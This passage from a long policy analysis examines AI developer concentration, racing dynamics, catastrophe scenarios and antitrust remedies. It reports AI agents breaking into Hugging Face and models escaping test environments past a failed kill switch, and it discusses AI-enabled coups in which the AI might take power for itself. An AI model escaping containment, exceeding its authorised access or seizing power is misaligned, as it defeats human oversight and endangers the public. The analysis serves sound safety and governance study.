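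The department had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

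The rulings show that a lab can make the government defend its actions in court, though the lab may still lose. The lost contract was worth only about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The designation probably did more damage through contractors and through other customers who worried about what the government might do next.

This was state power over a company, but it wasn't public accountability for AI safety. The department punished Anthropic after a disagreement over contract terms, not after an inquiry into harm Anthropic had caused. Anthropic's conditions would also have limited what the government could do with AI, so people who fear military misuse may see the company as a check on the department. But voters can remove a government, whereas they have no say over which uses Anthropic prohibits.

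### Does dependence on a few suppliers weaken government?

A government that depends on a single AI supplier has a weak bargaining position. Suppose an agency gets $1 billion of value a year from one lab's models and would need two years to replace them. Dropping the lab would cost the agency up to $2 billion. If another lab's model could immediately provide 90 percent of that value, the loss would be about $200 million over those two years, ignoring the expense of switching.

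The department could exclude Anthropic without giving up frontier AI because it had also awarded contracts to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Google and xAI in July. Four suppliers would be few for most industries, but they may be enough to give the department a choice if they don't all insist on the same conditions. If they did, the department would have to accept those conditions or use less capable models.

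Depending on a supplier can also give a government a reason to use its powers more aggressively. The designation that survived is based on the danger of continuing to build Claude into the department's systems. The more an agency relies on a product, the easier it is to argue that disagreement with the supplier threatens national security.

A government will find it harder to discipline a supplier when one department regulates the company and another needs it. An order that shut down a lab's models for a month might protect the public from one danger but disrupt work at hospitals, tax offices and the military, so officials may settle for promises to improve. However, having only a few large suppliers gives government buyers one advantage, because a purchasing rule that binds four companies can affect most frontier AI development without a new law.

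### Would more developers help?

Some of these failures, such as secrecy, would remain even if 50 companies were building frontier AI. Midjourney, which is much smaller than the leading labs, scored as low as xAI on transparency. A small developer may have even more reason to hide an accident, because one scandal could bankrupt it.

The gap in SB 53 also doesn't depend on market share. The law wouldn't have required a smaller developer to report the same break-in, and the smallest developers would have been exempt from many of its other duties because their revenue is below $500 million. An outside investigator would still have to examine millions of lines of AI-generated text and would struggle to find a trustworthy tool to read them. With 50 developers, the few qualified investigators would have to divide their time among more companies, though whether fewer labs are easier to regulate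 overall is a separate question.

Concentration makes other accountability failures worse. An evaluator that loses access to one of five similar leading labs can no longer examine a fifth of the frontier, compared with 2 percent if there were 50. Evaluators therefore have more reason to stay on good terms with each lab when there are few. Customers and governments that want to punish a developer also have fewer others to switch to.

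Fixed fines deter a company less as it grows. A $1 million penalty equals about 18 hours of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, compared with eight minutes for Anthropic. The EU's percentage-based fines avoid this problem without changing the number of companies. But a larger company can spend more on lawyers and lobbying, so it may be better able to delay or avoid the fine.

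## Does having few developers make an AI catastrophe more or less likely?

Having few developers makes some AI catastrophes more likely and others less likely. A catastrophe here means mass deaths or a lasting loss of most people's say in how they are governed. A small number of developers could make it easier for a small group to seize power, and could let one faulty model do damage in many places at once. But it also means less racing between developers, fewer companies to inspect and fewer places to steal a dangerous model from.

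No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so people argue about it from theory, simple models and smaller incidents.

### A small group could seize power

Anyone who takes over a country by force needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running and engineers to keep the power on. Coups can fail if too many of these people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse.

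This could happen only if AI became good enough to replace those people, a small group controlled AI that obeyed it, and nobody else could stop the group. Concentration affects who controls the AI and who could resist. If only three companies have the best systems, the leaders of any one of them face few rivals with comparable AI, and a head of government who wanted to misuse the technology would have fewer executives to win over or threaten.

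Employees have leverage over a company's leaders when the leaders need their work. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the board agreed to bring back the chief executive because most of the employees threatened to leave. The threat would have carried much less weight if AI had been able to do most of their work. Staff who wanted to stop a power grab would need the same leverage.

The weakest step is the assumption that nobody could stop the group. Several labs have similar models, open-weight models are only a few months behind, and armies have weapons that labs don't. A company would probably need a very large lead, which it might get if AI greatly sped up its research. A president who already commands an army might need a much smaller lead.

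A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* also objected that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it almost completely, because they couldn't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself, so an attempted coup might also make an AI takeover more likely. The reader added that if AI seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked, this would at least be evidence that developers had learned to make AI do what it's told.

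### The public could lose its leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that needs no coup. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any single breakthrough and without openly hostile AI.

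Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. For example, a company that replaces most of its workers could spend the money it saves on political efforts to weaken the laws that protect the workers who remain.

Drago and Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that compares AI to oil. Some oil-rich countries have done worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that lives off oil doesn't need to tax its people much, so it has less reason to pay for the schools and roads that make them productive. Drago and Laine think AI could give governments and companies a similar source of income.

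Income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. If a few AI companies paid most of that money instead, officials would have more reason to please them and less reason to worry about a general strike.

But people can keep political power after they lose economic power. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly from it. Pensioners in rich countries no longer work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. The argument is therefore more worrying for countries where elections are already weak, or where a government could use AI to ignore election results.

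*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. People who notice this may interrupt AI's progress, as American voters did when they rejected AI data centres in November 2026.

It is also unclear how much the number of developers matters here. Thirty AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as three, and competition might speed this up by lowering the price of AI. Who receives the income from AI probably matters more. Breaking up the labs would do little for workers if the same shareholders owned all the resulting companies. Drago and Laine want society to spread AI's capabilities widely and to "democratize institutions" as AI grows more powerful.

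### One fault could spread everywhere

If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model, a single fault could affect all of them at once. If that model had a 2 percent chance of developing a serious fault in any year, there would be a 2 percent chance each year that they would all fail together.

Now suppose users are split equally among five models, each with the same 2 percent chance of an independent fault. The chance that at least one model fails rises to almost 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵), but the chance that all five fail in the same year is about three in a billion (0.02⁵). On average, the same number of users experience a failure in both cases. With five models, failures are more frequent but much smaller, which is better if a hospital that loses its system can send patients to one that hasn't.

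This calculation depends on the faults being independent, and they may not be. Developers train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes learn from each other's outputs. Many also rely on the same chips and data centres. Having five developers would offer little protection if their models were nearly identical.

Most shared failures also fall well short of a catastrophe. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, but most affected organisations recovered within days. An AI failure would have to be harder to notice or reverse to do lasting damage.

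AI agents might cause that kind of failure because they can act quickly and in large numbers. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a single internal model. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. The break-in shows that many copies of a model can misbehave together, but it happened during one company's tests, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if thousands of customers were running the same faulty model.

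### Why fewer developers might be safer

The simplest argument for having few developers is that each additional one adds another chance for something to go wrong. If thieves have a 5 percent chance of stealing a dangerous model from each lab in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 14 percent with three labs and 40 percent with ten. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will misjudge the risk of a dangerous model and release it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

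In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risk from AI depends on which safeguards developers put in place, how carefully they test and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. If Amodei is right, every additional developer is another organisation that has to make these choices well.

Fewer developers could also find it easier to reach an agreement and keep it. Suppose each lab independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping a promise to slow down. The chance that all of them keep it is 77 percent with five labs, but only 36 percent with 20. With fewer labs, inspectors can also spend more time at each one, although they already have trouble getting enough access.

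These advantages are smaller than they look. A lab that holds one of only three frontier models is a more attractive target for spies, so its risk of theft may be higher than 5 percent. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the number of labs matters mainly for the most capable models. A merger of two American labs would also not reduce the number of labs in China.

### A model of the race

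The best-known argument about the number of developers concerns racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to be the first to build very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions.

In the model, every team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

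A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s*·*e*, so the expected gain is ε·*s*·*e*/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

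s = µ ÷ (e·n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*e*·*n*), or zero if µ is at least *e*·*n*. With µ = 1, it works out as follows:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |

At maximum enmity, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent. But in this version of the model, only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Five teams on fairly good terms face a 20 percent risk, compared with 50 percent for two bitter rivals. These percentages depend on made-up inputs and aren't forecasts.

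Having more teams can even reduce the risk slightly when skill matters much more than cutting corners. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent at µ = 4. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At µ = 1, where skill matters less, the same change raises the risk from 56 percent to 72 percent.

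Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, the risk rises from 50 percent when neither team knows either team's capability to 67 percent when both teams know both. A leader who can see that a rival is close behind has a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions.

The model leaves out a lot that matters for real labs. It has one race with one winner, losing teams can't cause accidents, nobody regulates the teams, and every team understands the risk perfectly. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of safety is that it slows the team down. A real monopolist might still skimp on safety to save money, or because it didn't believe the danger was real.

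The model also counts any AI that avoids disaster as a success for the winner, whatever the winner then does with it. If a team used a perfectly controllable system to take over the country, the model would count this as a good result for that team and, even at maximum enmity, as no worse for its rivals than an accident. The model therefore supports the claim that fewer teams have fewer accidents, but it doesn't show whether fewer teams are safer overall.

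### What the labs did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. This is very close to what the racing model predicts, since a team that keeps its safety level high while others don't is likely to lose the race.

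The lack of a check on Anthropic could also explain the episode. No outside body could hold the company to its promise, so it was free to withdraw the promise when it became hard to keep. On this view, having fewer rivals would have made the promise easier to keep but not binding.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the simplest version of the racing argument less well, because the company stopped on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August it paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Another model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed and that the company paused training of its most powerful models.

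OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it may have had other reasons to slow down. That month, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui also reported that Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be difficult.

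Days later, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down so that safety work could keep up, and wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Because there are so few frontier labs, the chief executives of three of them could publicly support slowing down within about a week, which would be much harder with 30 labs.

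Karpf agreed that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors was likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he asked why those same companies should be in charge of the solution, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning. A general slowdown would protect its lead as well as the public.

In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They said the company warned that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet was racing "to build it first". They also accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its interests, and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, the organisers cited the dropped pause commitments as evidence.

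Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The Center led the campaign and called the signatories a "rare coalition" in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner.

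The signatories don't agree on how many developers there should be. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon is a leading figure in a movement to speed up AI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models to anyone. They can all object to one company racing ahead, but some would prefer no frontier developers and others thousands. Their support for the statement is therefore weak evidence on whether concentration makes a catastrophe more likely.

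Some signatories also work for companies that compete with Anthropic or depend on openly available models. The statement is about Anthropic alone, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar promises. The stated reason for singling out Anthropic is that it presents itself as the safety company.

### Limits on how capable AI can become

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

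Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say in their proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens:

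loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A better model might have a perplexity of 6. The limit would therefore be a minimum, and labs would promise not to train a model with a perplexity below it until they had met the safety conditions.

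OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer published its equivalent figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. Two fierce competitors had exchanged information that labs rarely reveal, which supports the idea that a small group of developers can cooperate.

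Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Labs measure it after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. A lab could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable in that later stage, so the limit could push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks labs could easily game the measure.

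Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how large this loophole might be. Capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity has improved 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. An improvement that now takes a year would take about 23 months (12 ÷ 0.52). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially if a cap led labs to put all their effort into other methods.

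Sharing scores also has a downside. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the racing model, this kind of information makes labs cut corners. But the teams in that model can't make agreements. Real labs can, though they can't easily trust a limit unless they know their rivals are keeping to it. Sharing scores will probably help if a binding agreement follows and could make the race worse if none does.

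An agreement between two labs wouldn't be enough, since Google DeepMind, SpaceX, Meta and the Chinese labs could continue without them. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also violate antitrust law.

### The number of developers and the checks on each

OpenAI also says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Its *Built for broad benefit* adds that a future with broadly distributed power is safer. But having access to AI is different from controlling it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that Altman's vision gives everyone access to powerful AI without calling for many competing providers. More than a billion people can use ChatGPT, yet OpenAI can change it or withdraw it from any of them.

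The number of developers also matters less than it seems if some developers are under much stronger supervision than others. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophic accident if nobody supervises it, and that outside checks prevent some fraction of these accidents:

| Developers | Accidents prevented by checks | Combined risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 2% |
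| Two | None | 4% |
| One | Three-quarters | 0.5% |
| Five | Three-quarters | 2.5% |
| Five | Nine-tenths | 1% |

With these hypothetical numbers, two unsupervised firms are eight times as dangerous as one supervised firm. Five firms under very good supervision are safer than one unsupervised firm.

The table covers only accidents. A second developer doubles the risk of an accident if nobody supervises either of them, but it can also make a seizure of power harder, because its AI could help others detect and resist the attempt. A single supervised lab is only as safe as its supervisor. If a government controlled the only frontier lab and stopped obeying its own courts, no other lab's AI could help people resist.

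Formal checks can also fail in practice. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured commitments from OpenAI on the kind of decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume after a problem. The break-in happened even though the nonprofit that controls OpenAI kept full authority over those decisions.

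In the racing model, a regulator could reduce the risk of disaster by requiring every team to keep its safety level at 0.9 or higher. Teams that wanted to cut corners would all stop at 0.9. In the example with maximum enmity, the risk would fall to 10 percent, from 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five, so the number of teams would no longer affect it. But the regulator would have to be able to measure how safe each team's work was, and the dispute over perplexity shows that the labs don't yet agree on how to measure even their models' capabilities.

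## What could governments do about it?

Governments could block acquisitions, restrict what dominant companies do, build their own computing capacity, claim a share of AI profits, and change the rules on disclosure and shareholder voting. They have used most of these tools on other industries. Blocking a deal before it closes is usually easier than reducing the power a company already has.

### Blocking acquisitions

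Merger control stops companies from buying power over a market. In the United States, an agency that objects to a merger has to persuade a court that the merger may substantially lessen competition. The European Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court first, and the companies can then appeal.

Antitrust regulators have successfully opposed Nvidia before. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, the British company whose processor designs most phones use. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop the deal, which British and European authorities were also investigating. Nvidia gave up two months later. Arm stayed independent and now competes in data-centre chips.

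The main test today is Nvidia's agreement to buy the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

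The two companies mostly work in different layers, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is of little use here. Regulators instead ask whether Nvidia would have the ability and the incentive to disadvantage competitors. For example, Nvidia could make sure models on the site run smoothly on its own chips and leave AMD's customers to fix problems themselves.

Nvidia would have a financial incentive to make the change. Hugging Face's annual revenue is only $150 million, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026). Nvidia would lose $30 million a year if a fifth of that business left in protest, but would gain about $200 million in revenue if the change increased its data-centre sales by 0.1 percent at 2025 levels. Nvidia's ability to do this is less certain, because developers can copy open-weight models to another site, although moving would be a nuisance for those who have built their work around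 Hugging Face's tools.

MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that Nvidia's promise of openness will become the central issue in the antitrust reviews. Regulators could make the promise binding and appoint a monitor to test whether Hugging Face treats rival chips the same as Nvidia's. That would cost less than blocking the deal, but the monitor would have to keep up with software that changes every week.

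### Can the EU review the deal?

Hugging Face may be too small for the EU's merger rules to cover its acquisition. The rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies in a deal each have more than €250 million in annual revenue within the EU, and Hugging Face earns less than that worldwide. An alternative test lowers the threshold to €100 million, but Hugging Face probably falls below that too.

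The Commission got around this problem when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software manages AI chips. Italy's competition authority has a "call-in" power to examine some deals below the normal thresholds. It called in the purchase and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024.

Nvidia sued anyway, arguing that the Commission had flouted an earlier ruling by the EU's highest court, as Foo reported for Reuters. In that case, about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, the court ruled that the Commission can't take referrals from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves. At a hearing in March 2026, judges at the EU's General Court asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The General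 Court plans to rule on 16 December.

If the Commission wins, Italy could try the same route for Hugging Face. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that Italy can call in a deal if the companies' combined worldwide revenue is at least €5 billion and there are preliminary signs of a concrete risk to competition. Nvidia's revenue alone is far above €5 billion. If Nvidia wins, national authorities could still act on their own. Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* notes that some of them investigate small mergers as possible abuses of a dominant position.

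The Commission can review a deal and still approve it, as it did with Run:ai. But a recent judgment may help it block deals between companies that barely compete. In September 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop the hotel-booking company Booking from buying eTraveli, which sells flights. Schrepel (2026) explains in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* that an increase in market share "limited to a few tenths of a per cent" can be enough to block a deal if it would keep weak competition from improving. Schrepel considers the ruling narrow, and Booking can still appeal.

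Companies can also avoid merger review by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its staff instead of buying the company. Nvidia made such a deal with the chip start-up Groq, paying $20 billion for the license and hiring Groq's top executives. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia designed the deal to escape review. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials also want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

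The Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal wrote to the antitrust agencies about such "reverse acqui-hires", citing Google's $2.4 billion deal for the leaders of the coding start-up Windsurf and Nvidia's deal with Groq. A government could treat a deal as an acquisition when it combines a licence with hiring a company's key staff. It could also review minority stakes. SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech’s takeover of genAI* says EU merger law misses those that fall short of "decisive influence".

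The main objection to stricter merger control is that start-ups need buyers. A venture fund may rely on two or three sales to cover its losses on twenty companies. If the richest buyers can't bid, those sales bring in less and investors may back fewer start-ups. But a start-up that can't sell itself to a dominant company may grow to compete with it.

### Rules for dominant companies

Conduct rules leave a company intact but forbid certain uses of its position. The American case over Google's search engine shows how they can affect AI. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying phone and browser makers to make it the default. The government asked him to order Google to sell its Chrome browser. He declined in September 2025, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search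 data with qualified competitors.

The ban covers Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine. Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini, but it can't require the phone maker to exclude ChatGPT. AI companies may also qualify for the search data, which could help their models find current information. Mehta thought competition from AI had made a harsher remedy less necessary.

Almost five years passed between the government's complaint and the remedy, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. Both sides then appealed. Investigations of chip companies are slow too. The Justice Department under President Biden began examining Nvidia's conduct, and France's competition authority said in July 2026 its own long-running investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Bologa cites a report that the FTC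 is investigating Arm, which controls essential processor designs and also competes in data-centre chips.

The EU and Britain have tried to act faster by setting rules in advance. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission can designate large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow a list of obligations or face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The law covers cloud computing, but its automatic thresholds count users in a way that suits apps better than data centres. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether it should designate Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds anyway. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, wants the EU to consider adding foundation models to the law.

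Britain's competition authority can write specific rules for a company it finds to have "strategic market status". In October 2025 it gave Google's search business that status, covering its AI summaries but not the Gemini assistant. Such rules could also stop a phone maker from favouring its own shopping agent.

Rules set in advance still depend on a regulator willing to enforce them. Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express 'Grave Concern'* describes a letter in which civil society groups protested against reports that the European Commission had delayed a Digital Markets Act fine on Google's parent company. American pressure is one possible reason for caution. In another letter, the institute and more than 50 other signatories urged the Commission to resist the Trump administration's attacks on EU digital rules.

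### Separating clouds from labs

A government could go further and ban companies from owning both a large cloud business and a frontier lab. Google would have to sell either its cloud business or DeepMind, and Microsoft and Amazon might have to sell their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division whom Bologa quotes, worries about a dominant cloud provider that "privileges its own AI products", for example through better access to compute. Separation would remove the incentive to do this, so a regulator wouldn't have to catch each instance, as it does under conduct rules.

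The best-known American precedent is AT&T, which agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, eight years after the government sued. Rival long-distance companies then got equal access to local networks, and long-distance prices fell, though changes to the fees for connecting calls explain part of the fall.

Separating cloud companies from AI labs can also raise prices if both keep their market power. Suppose a service costs $20 per unit to provide and sells 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. A monopolist that owned both the cloud and the model would charge $60. If separate monopolists owned them, the cloud company would charge the lab $60 per unit, and the lab would add its own markup and charge customers $80. This problem shrinks if several labs compete, or if the cloud company charges a fixed fee instead of a markup on every unit.

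A strict ban would also stop Anthropic from setting up its own data centres to become less dependent on cloud providers. The government could avoid this by applying the ban only to companies that sell a lot of computing power to others.

### Public computing power

Governments can reduce dependence on the hyperscalers by paying for computing power themselves, but current programmes are tiny by comparison. The last column below uses the hyperscalers' 2026 spending pace of $770 billion a year:

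| Programme | Public money | How long hyperscalers take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that opened in 2025 | £225 million | About 3½ hours |
| A US national AI research resource, as a federal task force proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | About 30 hours |
| The EU's planned fund for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | About 11 days |

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. OpenAI was using more than 300 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

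A public programme on this scale can't train a frontier model, but it can pay for research on existing ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators accepted free use of a lab's models. Even a modest public fund could cover investigators' computing costs so that they wouldn't have to accept such help, though they would still need the lab's permission to see its internal models.

Public computing programmes send much of their money to Nvidia and TSMC, so they may strengthen the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain. During a shortage, government orders can push up prices for everyone else. The chips also age quickly, so a government that builds a supercomputer and then stops funding upgrades will soon have an outdated one.

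### Public shares in AI companies

Governments could also take shares in AI companies so that the public benefits from their growth. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in promised grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

A government that buys shares at the market price gets the same return as other investors, and taxpayers lose money if AI proves less profitable than expected. The public gains more than other investors only if the company provides shares below the market price, which works like a tax. The US government already takes 21 percent of companies' taxable profits, which is much like holding a large non-voting stake without having to buy it.

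Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. If a government owned 10 percent of a lab worth $1 trillion, a safety order that cut the lab's value by a tenth would cost the government $10 billion. The government would also have less reason to break up a monopoly whose profits it shared. Voting shares would add another danger, because a president could use them to influence what a lab builds and for whom. Non-voting shares would avoid that danger, but the financial conflict would remain.

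The windfall clause would share profits without public ownership. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. For example, a company might pledge 20 percent of its annual profits above 1 percent of world output. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe:

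20% × ($2 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $160 billion

No company has ever made anything close to $1.2 trillion in a year, so a company risks little by signing the promise today, but the clause might never pay out. If a company did make that much, somebody would have to enforce the clause against perhaps the richest company in history. The company would share the money from AI but keep control of the technology.

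*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) lists windfall sharing among the forms of cooperation that may conflict with competition law. If rivals agreed to give up some of their profits, each would have slightly less reason to compete. A pledge by one company alone wouldn't raise this problem.

### Disclosure and voting rules

Better disclosure would make circular financing easier to see, though it wouldn't prevent it. Governments could require chip companies to report how much of their revenue comes from customers they have funded. They could also require hyperscalers to list guarantees like Meta's for the Hyperion data centre next to their ordinary debt.

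American companies used to publish some of this information in a single table of their future obligations. After the energy company Enron hid debts in separate entities and collapsed in 2001, Congress demanded better disclosure of such arrangements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then required the table from most listed companies, but dropped the requirement in 2020. Bringing it back would cost companies little, since they already track what they owe.

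Companies may object that detailed disclosure would reveal their prices to competitors. Regulators could collect the details confidentially and publish only totals. Disclosure by listed companies would still miss some of the risk, because private credit funds and labs without public shares don't have to file the same reports.

Limits on supervoting shares would reduce founders' power. In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked the main American stock exchanges to make extra votes expire after seven years unless shareholders renewed them. If this rule had applied to Meta from its first share sale in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes would have come up for renewal in 2019.

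The SEC may not be able to limit supervoting shares by itself. In 1988 it adopted a rule against taking votes away from existing shareholders, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1990 because Congress hadn't given the agency that power. Exchanges have little reason to set a limit themselves, since founders can list their companies elsewhere. Hong Kong lost Alibaba's share sale to New York in 2014 and started allowing supervoting shares four years later.

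It isn't clear that equal votes would make AI safer. They would move power from founders to investors, who might push a lab to release its models sooner. A limit on unequal voting rights that exempted independent bodies such as Anthropic's trust would reduce that risk, although the trust would then answer to even fewer people.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law may prevent labs from cooperating on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and plain agreements to limit output almost automatically, but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. Labs could probably defend a shared safety test, but a joint promise to train models more slowly looks much more like a limit on output.

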